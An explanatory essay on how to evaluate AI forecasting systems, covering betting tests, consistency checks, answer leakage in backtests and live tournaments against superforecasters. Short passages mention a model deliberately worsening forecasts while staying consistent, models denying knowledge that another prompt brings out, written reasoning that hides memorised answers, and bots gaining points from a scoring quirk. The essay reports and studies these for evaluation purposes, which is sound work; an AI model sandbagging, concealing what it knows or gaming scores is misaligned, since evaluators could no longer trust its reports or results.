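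A model that bets according to its forecasts has its wealth multiplied by p/b if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − b) if it doesn't. Shafer (2019), in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication*, points out that the final wealth is a likelihood ratio. A model that has turned $1 into $20 gave the actual outcomes 20 times the probability that the market gave them. If the model's probabilities are right, no other way of betting makes the logarithm of its wealth grow faster on average. Shafer suggests that multiplying the money by 5 might merit attention, while a factor of 100 or 1,000 might be considered conclusive.

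With a price of 50% and a correct forecast of 60%, the model stakes a fifth of its wealth on each bet. This multiplies its money by 1.2 if the event happens and by 0.8 if it doesn't. The natural logarithm of its wealth grows by an average of 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8, or 0.020, per bet. Since ln 20 is about 3.0, growing $1 to $20 takes about 150 bets on average. The model has an 80% chance of reaching $20 within roughly 220 bets.

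This seems surprisingly quick compared with the 785 questions in the earlier calculation, which also involved 10-point disagreements. The main reason is that the earlier test checked whether the model's average edge was above zero, while betting tests whether the prices are right. If the prices are right, the model's average edge is −0.01, and it is easier to tell +0.01 from −0.01 than from zero. An ordinary one-sided 5% test of whether the prices are right would also need only about 150 questions for 80% power, but the evaluator would have to fix that number in advance.

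A successful bettor has therefore shown that it could exploit errors in market prices, but not that its forecasts were more accurate than those prices. It might only have exploited a known bias, like the one in Kalshi's political prices.

Overconfidence is as damaging in betting as in scoring. If the model forecasts 70% when the true probability is 60% and the price is 50%, the betting wealth slowly shrinks. A wrong forecast of 100% loses everything, and no later forecast can win it back. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm". One protection is to split the starting dollar, betting half on the model's forecasts and half on forecasts moved partway toward the price. Total wealth is then at least half of what the better strategy would have earned with the whole dollar.

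Dividing the money also works for questions with related outcomes. An evaluator can multiply the results of successive bets if each is fair given everything that has already happened, but can't do this for seven simultaneous contracts on one election. For those, the evaluator can put a seventh of the money on each contract and add up the proceeds. This is valid however closely the outcomes are related, so nobody has to estimate the correlation, although the model's wealth will grow more slowly.

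The same accounting explains the Bonferroni correction. In Shafer's example, a scientist spends $1 on each of 20 tests, loses the first 19 and wins $20 on the last. This is not impressive, because the scientist has only recovered the $20 spent. An evaluator who gives $1 to each of 500 models should similarly wait for one of them to reach $10,000, which is 20 times the total investment. At 0.020 nats per bet, this takes about 460 bets, compared with 150 for a single model tested alone.

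Evaluators can also extend a test with questions that nobody had planned to ask, since a bettor may put its winnings into any new bet. The principle that allows this is separate from Ville's inequality, which is about how high wealth can climb in a sequence of fair bets. People sometimes say that the inequality authorizes the new bets, which Shafer (2023), in *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis*, calls "a careless formulation" and admits to having used.

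In *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, Choe and Ramdas (2021) adapted these ideas to measure the average difference between two forecasters' Brier scores. They compared Las Vegas betting odds with the forecasts of FiveThirtyEight, a statistics website, on 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The odds were more accurate by between 0.0006 and 0.0027, with 95% confidence, but this became clear only after about 10,000 games. If the true edge was about 0.0016 and the odds were exactly right, the earlier formula would require about 5,000 games, so a test that can be stopped at any time needs more games.

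Choe and Ramdas also distinguish the claim that a forecaster is never better than its rival from the claim that it is no better on average. They imagine a forecaster that is slightly better on Sundays and much worse on every other day. A powerful test could reject the first claim, which they find confusing because the rival is generally better. But an evaluator looking for private information might still care about the Sundays, because such information may help on only a few questions.

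### Why investment records take so long

Betting also gives a way to state the efficient market hypothesis. In *Game-Theoretic Capital Asset Pricing in Continuous Time*, Vovk and Shafer (2018) interpret it as the claim that a speculator with limited means can't beat a particular market index by a large factor. They need no assumptions about investors' beliefs, their preferences or the probabilities behind price movements. This avoids part of the joint-hypothesis problem because the evaluator doesn't need a theory of fair returns, but someone still has to choose the index.

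Investors usually judge a record by its Sharpe ratio, the average yearly return above cash divided by the standard deviation of those returns. After Y years, the standard error of the average is the yearly standard deviation divided by √Y. The t-statistic is the average divided by its standard error, so it equals the Sharpe ratio times √Y. A fund with a ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years to reach an expected t of 2, the usual threshold for significance. At that point it has about an even chance of passing the test, and it needs about 31 years to have an 80% chance.

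Betting doesn't make the test much shorter. If the fund's returns are steady enough to treat as a continuous process, money bet at the best possible stake grows relative to cash by half the square of the Sharpe ratio, or 0.125 nats a year. At that rate, multiplying the money by 20 would take about 24 years.

Forecasting questions can provide evidence much faster because hundreds of independent ones can resolve in a year. For the perfect forecaster with 10-point disagreements, the expected t-statistic is 0.1√n, so 400 questions provide as much evidence as the fund's 16 years. An AI system that trades thousands of contracts may get this benefit, but only if the contracts don't all depend on the same few events.

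### Checks that need no outcomes

Each of these tests gives a result only after the events happen. A consistency check compares a forecaster's answers with each other instead, so it works immediately, even for questions about 2040. A model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup should give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although the check can't show which.

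*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions with 1,220 variants. When asked for the probabilities of an event and its opposite, GPT-4 gave answers whose sum differed from 100% by more than 20 points in 10.9% of cases. It strongly violated Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of A given B to that of B given A, in 58.8% of cases. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

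Such errors don't rule out superhuman ability. Fluri and colleagues ran similar checks on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any person. Rotating the board doesn't change who should win in a position without pawns or castling, but it sometimes changed Leela's evaluation drastically. When Leela searched eight times as many positions before each evaluation, the number of failures fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

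*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measured a model's inconsistency as the profit a trader could lock in by betting against its forecasts. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the presidency, a trader who bets against both will profit whoever wins. The researchers applied ten such checks to forecasters built on eight language models, using questions whose outcomes they knew, to see whether the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

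How well consistency predicted accuracy depended on the check. The best check tests whether the probability of A, times the probability of B given A, equals the probability of both. Inconsistency on this check had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For the check on an event and its opposite, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so less consistent forecasters tended to be somewhat more accurate on the news questions. Few forecasters were tested, and more capable models may simply be better at both consistency and accuracy.

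Making a forecaster more consistent did not reliably make it more accurate. The researchers built a system that adjusted a model's answers to remove contradictions. The adjusted answers did better on the checks the system was built to satisfy, but not reliably on other checks or in Brier score. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks without knowing anything, and one that copies a consistent set of market prices passes all of them without having any edge over the market.

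Consistency checks may be more useful for spotting a model that holds back. Fluri and colleagues suggest using them to detect dishonest answers, assuming that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. To stay consistent, a model that deliberately worsened one forecast would also have to adjust its answers to every related question, including ones it had not yet seen.

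## Tests on past events and the ways answers leak

A backtest can cover thousands of questions in an afternoon. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) drew 3,000 test questions from a public record of more than 600,000 settled Polymarket contracts. A sample that large mostly rules out luck as the explanation for a good score, but it doesn't reduce leakage.

A leaked answer looks just like private information. In both cases the model disagrees with the market price, turns out to be right, and couldn't have justified its forecast from the public evidence available at the time. Checks for private information also give positive results when answers leak. For example, either one can produce an edge that appears only on certain questions and vanishes when the evaluator removes the model's documents.

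In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) ran several language models through the same forecasting system on 1,610 past questions, made from 322 prediction market contracts at five dates each. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 0.1076, better than the market price's 0.1106. But 17% of its search queries had returned news from after the forecast date, which affected 57% of the questions. The other models used such leaks less effectively. How much leaks depends on how a model searches, so an evaluator can't check a search tool with one model and assume it is safe for the next.

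### How few leaked answers it takes

Suppose the market's Brier score is 0.08, and a model copies the price except on 4 questions in 100, where it has seen the answer. On those questions it scores 0 instead of an average of 0.08, so its overall edge is 0.04 × 0.08, or about 0.003, which is about as large as the AIA Forecaster's lead over superforecasters. Leaks on hard questions matter more. When the price is 50%, a leaked answer improves the score on that question by 0.25, so 13 such leaks in 1,000 questions would produce the same edge.

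Statistical tests would not reveal that this model's edge is false. The model never does worse than the market on any question, so adding questions only makes the edge more statistically significant. It would also never lose money in a betting test.

### Answers in the model's memory

Developers may add newer data after the main training run, so a model can have information from after its stated cutoff. Paleka and colleagues asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when President Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023. The model reported no knowledge of a meeting, which fits its stated cutoff of October 2023. When a system prompt put the cutoff in November, the model described their summit of November 15. This may have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit. Still, a model may deny having information that a different prompt brings out. Paleka and colleagues suggest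 leaving a gap of a few months between the stated cutoff and the events used in the test.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, measured how much memory can improve a model's score by comparing two models on the same questions from the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions later than both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, scoring 0.21 against DeepSeek's 0.23. Memory therefore improved DeepSeek's score by roughly 0.07 to 0.09 per question, over 20 times the edge in the example above.

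The study mainly tested whether a model can forget on request. It used 477 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Some resolved before the knowledge cutoffs of all nine models, and the rest resolved after them. Human forecasters found the two groups about equally hard (with scores of 0.232 and 0.243), while the models averaged 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed just 48% of the gap.

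Reading the models' reasoning didn't expose the problem. In an automated audit, over 98% of the written reasoning contained no reference to later facts, but the models still had an advantage on earlier questions. Models trained to reason made slightly fewer such references than other models, yet had a larger remaining gap (0.097 against 0.067). A sensible explanation is therefore poor evidence of where a forecast came from, which is also a problem for anyone looking for private information.

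Li, Li and Cong found no comparable drop. They gave models questions without search results, and four versions of Anthropic's Claude scored 0.196 to 0.220 on events up to the end of 2024 and 0.183 to 0.192 on events from mid-2025 onward. Three of the four had training cutoffs later than mid-2025, so not all of the later events were new to them. But the fourth, Claude Opus 4.1, also did no better on the older events.

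The two results may be compatible if models mostly remember famous events. On the older contracts, the Claude models did at least as well on heavily traded questions as on obscure ones, but on the newer contracts they did worse. This could also explain why Li and colleagues' instruction to forget closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for geopolitics, where wars and elections get far more coverage.

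Memory can also distort comparisons between models. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models about events on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. Large commercial models seemed 35.8% better than small ones that run on a personal computer, but the gap was 8.9% on 94 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff.

### Look-ahead bias in finance

Finance researchers call this problem look-ahead bias. It is hard to avoid because a convincing test of a trading strategy needs many years of returns, and a modern model's training data covers nearly all of those years. Li, Li and Cong credit Alejandro Lopez-Lira and colleagues with formalizing the difficulty for economic forecasts in 2025. A model can produce the same record by remembering outcomes as by predicting them, so researchers cannot tell which it did using data from the training period, however much they have.

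One test is to compare a strategy's returns before and after the model's training cutoff. If the strategy earned 2% a month until the cutoff and nothing since, it probably relied on the model's memory of past events. But the period after the cutoff is usually short. A strategy with a good annual Sharpe ratio of 1 has an expected t-statistic of only 1 after a year, so a year of poor returns could be bad luck.

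Financial databases can leak later information even when the model doesn't. Paleka and colleagues give the example of Enron, which collapsed in an accounting scandal and in 2002 drastically revised its earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many databases no longer show the original figures, so a model that looks up Enron's 1999 earnings in one of them learns something that investors didn't know at the time. Failed companies can also be missing from a test, because researchers often generate questions from news articles and journalists stop writing about companies that have failed.

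### Answers in search results

Most forecasting systems search the web, and testers often rely on the search engine's date filter to hide later news. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested these filters on 393 resolved Metaculus questions by searching Google and DuckDuckGo for pages dated before each question opened. A language model then judged whether the pages, about 39,000 from Google and 34,000 from DuckDuckGo, gave away the answer. At least one page did so for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

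Many of these pages had changed since their official date. A missile database first published in 2017 listed North Korean launches up to 2023. Other pages leaked answers through material around the main text, such as an unaltered 2016 article whose "related articles" box mentioned a launch in December 2023. One page gave 2020 as the date of its last update but described Finland joining NATO in 2023, so checking the page's own dates wouldn't have caught the leak. A page can also leak an answer by not mentioning an event. For example, a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran that runs to 2025 and mentions no war shows that there was none by 2024.

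El Lahib and colleagues then gave gpt-oss-120b different sets of pages for 93 questions from 2025 whose answers Google had revealed. With leak-free pages it scored 0.242, almost the same as with no pages (0.244). With the pages that leaked most, its score improved to 0.108. If 41% of a test's questions gained that much, the average score would improve by about 0.055. This estimate is rough because a real forecaster would see the leaking pages among many clean ones. The same model also judged the leaks and made the forecasts, so it may have misread some pages the same way both times. In a check of 134 pages, human annotators agreed with the model's rating 76% of the time.

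Answers to recent questions leak less, because pages have had less time to change. About 46% of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

A search engine can leak answers even if the pages haven't changed since they were published, because it ranks old pages by what people care about now. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a filter for pages from before December 2018, a year before the COVID-19 pandemic. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which few people outside the field had heard of then. A forecaster that saw those results in a backtest could guess that something involving a virus would happen there.

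### Questions that give themselves away

A question can also leak its own answer. Suppose a question written in 2021 was whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, which she would have reached in 2026. A backtest run in 2025 could include it only if it had already resolved, so the answer must be no. Paleka and colleagues found the same flaw in a 2024 question set by Danny Halawi and colleagues, which included only questions that had resolved by January 2024. One question was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could have resolved that early only if the answer was yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in that set had this problem, and at least 10% in another set. The first figure is close to the 4 in 100 that can create an edge of 0.003 if the model detects that it is in a backtest.

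Testers can avoid this by including a question only if they could have checked every possible answer by the time of the test. This rule doesn't stop leaks from questions written from news articles, which mostly report things that happened. One such question asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask this unless it had happened. To see how much such wording reveals, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions of this kind and gave it no news. It picked the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

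### Prices older than the model's news

Old prices, like the ten-day-old ones on ForecastBench, may not reflect important news. In June 2025, for example, Elon Musk announced that the AI model Grok 4 would come out just after July 4, and the market's estimate of the chance that it would come out that year jumped to 95–99%. If the price had been 80% the day before, a model that read the announcement and answered 97% would score about 0.04 better than the old price.

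FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* found this problem in a 2024 study that compared a model with Manifold prices from April 15, 2024. The researchers ran the model later and relied on Google's filter to hide news published in between. FutureSearch sells AI forecasting and acknowledges a conflict of interest, since its work would be worth much less if simple systems could do the same job.

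### The "superhuman" forecaster of 2024

In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (September 2024), Phan, Zeng and colleagues announced FiveThirtyNine, a bot that combined GPT-4o with a search engine. On 177 past Metaculus questions, the bot was 87.7% accurate (±1.4 points), compared with 87.0% for the site's crowd of forecasters. They called it superhuman because such crowds usually outperform individual people.

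The test relied on GPT-4o knowing nothing about events after October 2023 and on the search engine's date filter. Readers soon questioned both in *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. One searched for "Israel attack on Iran", the subject of a test question, and limited the results to pages from before October 2023. The first result was dated August 2022 but included updates from April 2024. The bot's code looked for tags showing when a page had last changed, but such tags are often missing or wrong.

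Halawi then ran the bot's code on 324 new questions that had all opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd scored 0.141. He pointed out that GPT-4o had information that Mike Johnson had become Speaker of the US House in late October 2023, which was the subject of a Metaculus question. The test was informal, and one reader wanted it checked before trusting it. But bad luck is unlikely to explain the gap, which would be almost four standard errors even if the bot and the crowd typically differed by 25 points.

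FutureSearch added that the bot had beaten the crowd only after Phan and colleagues adjusted its forecasts, and that they hadn't adjusted the crowd's in the same way. The bot's Brier score was 0.0999 before the adjustment and 0.0934 after it, while the crowd's was 0.0952. Seeing the answers to three or four of the 177 questions would typically be enough to produce that lead.

### The AIA Forecaster

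The AIA Forecaster, built at Bridgewater AIA Labs in New York, has been tested more carefully. Ten copies of a language model, normally OpenAI's o3, research each question separately, choosing each search based on what they have already found. They can't visit the main prediction markets. Each copy makes a forecast, and a supervising model then looks for disagreements and runs more searches to settle them. The system uses the supervisor's forecast if the supervisor is highly confident in it, and otherwise uses the average of the ten.

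Language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%, so the system then makes the forecast more extreme, changing p to pᵃ/(pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ) with a = √3. This turns 60% into 67% and 80% into 92%. On past ForecastBench questions, a single copy scored 0.1182, the average of ten scored 0.1140, and the supervisor's version scored 0.1125. This adjustment lowered the score to 0.1076.

| Test | Forecasts | AIA Forecaster | Comparator |
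|---|---|---|---|
| Past ForecastBench questions | 498 | 0.1076 | 0.1110 (superforecasters) |
| Later version of the same set | 602 | 0.1099 | 0.1152 (superforecasters) |
| Past market questions | 1,610 | 0.1258 | 0.1106 (market price) |
| Live markets | 64 | 0.1002 | 0.1111 (market price) |

The system's lead over superforecasters on the 498 questions is 0.0034, with a p-value of 0.15, so Alur and colleagues call their performance statistically indistinguishable. The test used ForecastBench's questions after many of the answers were known, so it lacked a forward test's protection against leaked answers. Alur and colleagues avoided the flaw that FutureSearch had found in the 2024 claim by making the superforecasters' predictions more extreme too. Their system still came out ahead at the setting that worked best for the superforecasters.

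To look for leaks, Alur and colleagues had a language model flag suspicious search results, and people checked 502 results by hand. Among those 502, only 16 of the model's 81 flags were correct, and it missed 9 of the 25 real leaks. The team estimated from this that 1.65% of search results leaked. Removing all flagged results changed the score of a simpler version of the system from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Replacing the forecast with 50% on every question with at least five flags raised it to 0.1166.

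These changes are much smaller than the lead, but the checks don't cover the leaks that the model missed. The 1.65% is also a share of search results, and one question can involve several. In the gpt-oss-120b case, the share of questions affected was over three times the share of leaking queries. At the same ratio, leaks would have affected about 5.5% of questions here. If each leak revealed the whole answer, they would account for 0.055 × 0.111, or about 0.006, nearly twice the lead. Most leaks probably reveal less than that, so leakage may well have had little effect, as the checks suggest. But the lead is so small that the backtest can't rule out leakage as the cause.

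Answers couldn't leak this way in the live test, which ran in August 2025. The AIA Forecaster beat the market price by 0.011 on the 64 contracts that closed in time, but Alur and colleagues say that is too few to tell the two apart. Detecting an edge of that size would take about 720 questions under the assumptions of the earlier sample-size calculation (a perfect forecaster and even odds). The live test also had no superforecasters to compare with.

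On the 1,610 past market questions, the AIA Forecaster was less accurate than the market price, but combining the two seemed to improve on the price alone. A weighted average, with about a third of the weight on the AIA Forecaster and the rest on the price, scored 0.106, which is better than the price's 0.111. If that result holds up, the AIA Forecaster has information that the price lacks. But leaked answers would also improve the average, so a forward test would be much better evidence.

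### What the remedies leave open

Forward tests are the most reliable way to prevent outcomes from leaking, but they don't solve the problem of old prices, and some contracts stay open after the event is effectively over. A Manifold trader commenting in the LessWrong discussion calls betting on events that have already happened "super common". An AI system that quickly notices such contracts may gain an edge without predicting anything.

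Another option is to use a frozen model with no search. Its weights can't contain anything from after its release, so the release date is a safer limit on its knowledge than the stated cutoff. But the model also misses news it could legitimately use. Without search, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.361 on the live markets, much worse than answering 50% every time. Developers are also releasing models sooner after their cutoffs and replacing them faster, which leaves fewer past events to test on.

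Archived search replaces the live web with copies of pages saved before the event. This keeps out later edits and sidebars, and El Lahib and colleagues recommend it, though they didn't test it. FutureSearch built a system that returns only archived pages but still orders them by Google's current ranking, so hindsight can affect which pages the model reads first. Simple keyword matching would avoid that but give worse results. Deleting every page that contains later information can make a question easier than it was at the time, because the original version of an edited page may have pointed to the wrong answer.

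Researchers could also train a model only on text from before a certain date, but they would have to date the text correctly, the same problem that makes search filters fail. Such a model could still benefit from its designers' hindsight. DeHaan's fund model, for instance, learned only from old data, but its designers knew what had happened since. Training a model on later outcomes to teach it to forecast also leaks answers, because the model partly learns what happened instead of how to predict.

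An evaluator can match prices in time by recording the market price at the moment of the latest news the model could have seen. Douven did this for models without search by using the price at each model's training cutoff, and the market was still much more accurate than the models. The method is less reliable in thin markets, where the last trade may be several days old, and it doesn't correct for leaked outcomes.

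Placebo questions can show whether a test leaks answers. An evaluator mixes in questions about past events that nobody could have predicted, such as whether a lottery's first number was odd. A forecaster that hasn't seen the results should answer about 50%, so a run of confident, correct answers means that outcomes are leaking. If 4% of answers leak, 100 placebos have a 98% chance of including at least one leaked answer, and 50 have an 87% chance. It is hard to choose placebos that leak as easily as the real questions. Lottery numbers get much less coverage than wars or elections, so a model may have learned who won an election but not which numbers were drawn.

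## Live tournaments against expert human forecasters

Live tournaments are forward tests, so outcomes can't leak into them. Two organizations run tournaments that compare AI systems with people with excellent forecasting records. The people were clearly ahead in both tournaments in 2025, but by mid-2026 the gap was too small for either to measure.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which has 500 questions per round. The institute generates half of them automatically from data series, such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. It takes the other half, called market questions, from the forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The two halves count equally toward a forecaster's overall score.

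Since March 2026 the institute has published scores on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always answering 50% earns 50 points, and perfect foresight earns 100. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the standings for September 2026. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialized AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models with no special tuning just over 61. The 0.1-point gap at the top is a difference of about 0.0006 in Brier score. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with an edge that small would need about 13,000 even-odds questions to demonstrate it.

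The top two scores also come from different questions. Superforecasters last took part in 2024, and Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds acknowledge in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the latest models and the superforecasters have no questions in common. The institute therefore adjusts scores for difficulty. For example, suppose a reference forecaster scores 0.15 on the 2024 questions and 0.12 on the 2026 ones, which suggests that the newer questions are easier. Superforecasters who scored 0.10 in 2024 beat the reference by 0.05, while an AI system that scored 0.08 in 2026 beats it by only 0.04. The superforecasters then rank higher despite their worse raw score. The adjustment is inaccurate if the reference forecaster does unusually well on one set of questions for a reason other than difficulty.

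The index can also change when nobody's accuracy has, so only scores from the same date are comparable. The superforecasters' published figure once fell by 4.7 points in four months because the level used to rescale it had risen.

In January 2026 superforecasters led the best AI systems by 0.017 in Brier score, a gap equal to about a year of AI progress. Bastani and colleagues extrapolated that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. In July the institute announced that AI had probably already caught up.

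Superforecasters were still first on the overall leaderboard in July, but their lead was small enough to be luck. The closest system, from the forecasting company Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41 in a test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two submissions from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

A large p-value is only weak evidence that the AI systems are as good as superforecasters, and it doesn't show that they are better. The true gap may be small, or the test may be too imprecise to detect a large one. The p-value of 0.14 for DeepMind's system corresponds to a superforecaster lead of about 1.1 standard errors. For someone with no prior opinion, this makes superforecasters about 86% likely to be more accurate than DeepMind's system. The figure for Cassi's system is 59%.

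An evaluator can conclude that an AI system is better only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies on the side of zero that favors the AI. To conclude that the two are practically equal, the evaluator has to choose a margin in advance, such as 0.01 in Brier score, and the whole interval has to fall within that margin of zero. The Forecasting Research Institute says that its overlapping intervals are more consistent with parity than with AI superiority, but warns that the results may shift as more questions resolve.

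On market questions alone, Cassi's system became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters. The institute considers this important because market questions often require judgment about one-off events, while data-series questions mostly reward looking things up. On a preliminary leaderboard for the data-series questions, 17 submissions ranked above superforecasters.

Models have lost leads on that leaderboard before. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that four DeepMind models were above the superforecasters in March 2026, but three had dropped below them by mid-April as more questions resolved. However, the institute's analysis suggests that these early rankings are fairly stable, so many of the 17 may keep their places.

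New human forecasts would settle more than further analysis of the old ones. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, and Harford reported that the institute was still gathering forecasts. In mid-November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July result as the evidence from ForecastBench.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, argues that superforecasters performed well below their best in the 2024 exercise. They answered many questions under severe time pressure and did not work in teams. About eight people forecast each question, whereas even a basic client order gets at least 16, who can update their forecasts as news arrives and have others challenge their reasoning. Experiments in the Good Judgment Project found that teams outperform individuals, so the 2024 scores probably understate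 what superforecasters can achieve, though nobody has measured by how much on these questions.

Good Judgment also thinks the questions favor machines. Data series have long histories and clear base rates, and developers now know which series ForecastBench uses, so they can prepare for them. Some market questions are similar. Good Judgment's example is whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can mostly answer from climate data. Its clients more often ask about new situations with little data.

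In April 2026 superforecasters led by a wide margin on market questions, scoring 80.3 on the index against 75.8 for the nearest AI system (Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059). Good Judgment treated this as the best evidence that people were still ahead where judgment mattered. Cassi's result in July weakens that argument, although an AI system can do well on market questions by using market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. Cassi's system makes its own forecast, compares it with the market price, and has a language model reconsider if they differ widely. According to Bastani and colleagues, this step improved an earlier version's Brier score by nearly 0.01. Some of the system's lead over superforecasters may therefore come from what traders know.

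Good Judgment's own evidence that people are better is also limited. The company cites a Financial Times comparison on US interest-rate decisions, in which superforecasters gave a 100% chance of a cut in September 2025 while an AI system was at one point below 90%. The cut happened, so if the AI system's forecast was 88%, the superforecasters' Brier score on that question was better by 0.014. A forecast of 100% gets a perfect score whenever the event happens, so it takes many such forecasts to tell good judgment from overconfidence.

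### Professionals and bots on the same questions

Metaculus avoids the outdated comparison in FutureEval, a tournament series in which people and forecasting bots answer the same questions at nearly the same time. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyzes the spring 2026 season, in which 173 bots forecast 297 questions. Ten professionals, whom Metaculus chose for their track records, forecast 99 of those questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots had only the last hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

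Metaculus combined the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast, mostly by taking the median, and did the same for the ten best bots. It chose those bots by their results on the other 198 questions, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through luck on the 99 shared ones.

The head-to-head score is 100 × ln(B/P), where B and P are the probabilities that the bot team and the professional team gave to the outcome that occurred. If the bots gave it 60% and the professionals 66%, the score is −9.5. An average of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did.

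| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 (estimated from the p-value) |

The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is about four standard errors, so it is almost certainly real. In July 2026, Good Judgment was still citing Metaculus's finding that its professionals led "by a large margin". That was true of most earlier seasons, but Metaculus did not publish its spring analysis until September.

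Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the latest gap. The summer test was less precise than the spring one, so a real difference could have gone undetected. The p-value implies that the gap was about 0.08 standard errors, which puts the standard error at about 3.2 points. The true gap would have to be 2.8 times that, or about 9 points, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. On even-odds questions, a team that always gives the true probability would lead by roughly 9 points if its rival were 20 percentage points off every time. The test would miss a gap half as large about 70% of the time.

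By the same calculation, the spring test could reliably detect a gap of about 5 points. The average of the two seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, is −1.0 points, with a 95% interval of about −4 to 2. The best bots as a team may be slightly better than the professionals or somewhat worse, but they are very unlikely to be 10 points worse, as they were in 2024.

People still do better individually. In the summer, four of the ten professionals outscored every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

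Metaculus also found bots gaining points without forecasting any better. Some questions had whole-number answers, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, but initially accepted forecasts on a continuous scale. A bot could put all its probability on whole numbers by submitting a curve with a spike at each one, while people had to shape their curves by clicking on a screen. Metaculus then converted the questions to a format that removed the advantage. Someone who saw only the scores might have mistaken this advantage for greater knowledge of aircraft deliveries.

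### The Metaculus Cup

In the Metaculus Cup, people and bots compete on a single leaderboard over about fifty questions a season. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that people finished first and second in spring 2026 and a bot from the company Preseen finished third. Metaculus users then gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer cup.

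On August 20, with the summer cup still under way, a bot called Laertes was first. People were second and third, and bots held five of the top ten places. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares these standings to exhibition results, which don't establish that AI systems are as good as people. De Neufville works with Preseen, so this caution is against the company's interest.

Rank in a single cup depends partly on how active a forecaster is. Points accumulate across questions, and Metaculus's standard score covers a question's whole lifetime, so forecasters benefit from answering every question, starting early and continuing to update. In the spring FutureEval tournament, which also ranked bots by total points, Preseen-Chestnut averaged 18.3 points per question but finished fifth, behind two bots with lower averages (16.9 and 16.0). It had answered only about 228 questions,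 while the third-place bot had answered nearly all 297.

Luck matters even more. The top ten bots in that tournament averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points, each with a 95% interval about 8.5 points wide. With only 50 questions of the same kind, the intervals would be about 21 points wide, nearly four times the gap between the highest and lowest of those averages. A company can also enter several bots, as Preseen did in the spring tournament, which improves the chance that one of them will finish near the top.

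The rankings changed a lot between the two cups. Two people and two bots (Laertes and manticAI) from the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer, but Preseen-Chestnut had fallen to 40th. The two bots' repeated high placement is better evidence of skill than any single result, much as superforecasters' repeated success was in earlier tournaments.

### How parity can arise from public facts

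People working from public sources achieved about the same accuracy as the best AI systems, so the systems' scores don't require private information. AI systems can also collect public facts that few people would bother to look for. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do a week of human research in half an hour. For one cup question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic documents from Ethiopia's election board. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. If a newsletter led the system to forecast a papal visit with unusual confidence, an evaluator might wrongly suspect that it had a source inside the Vatican.

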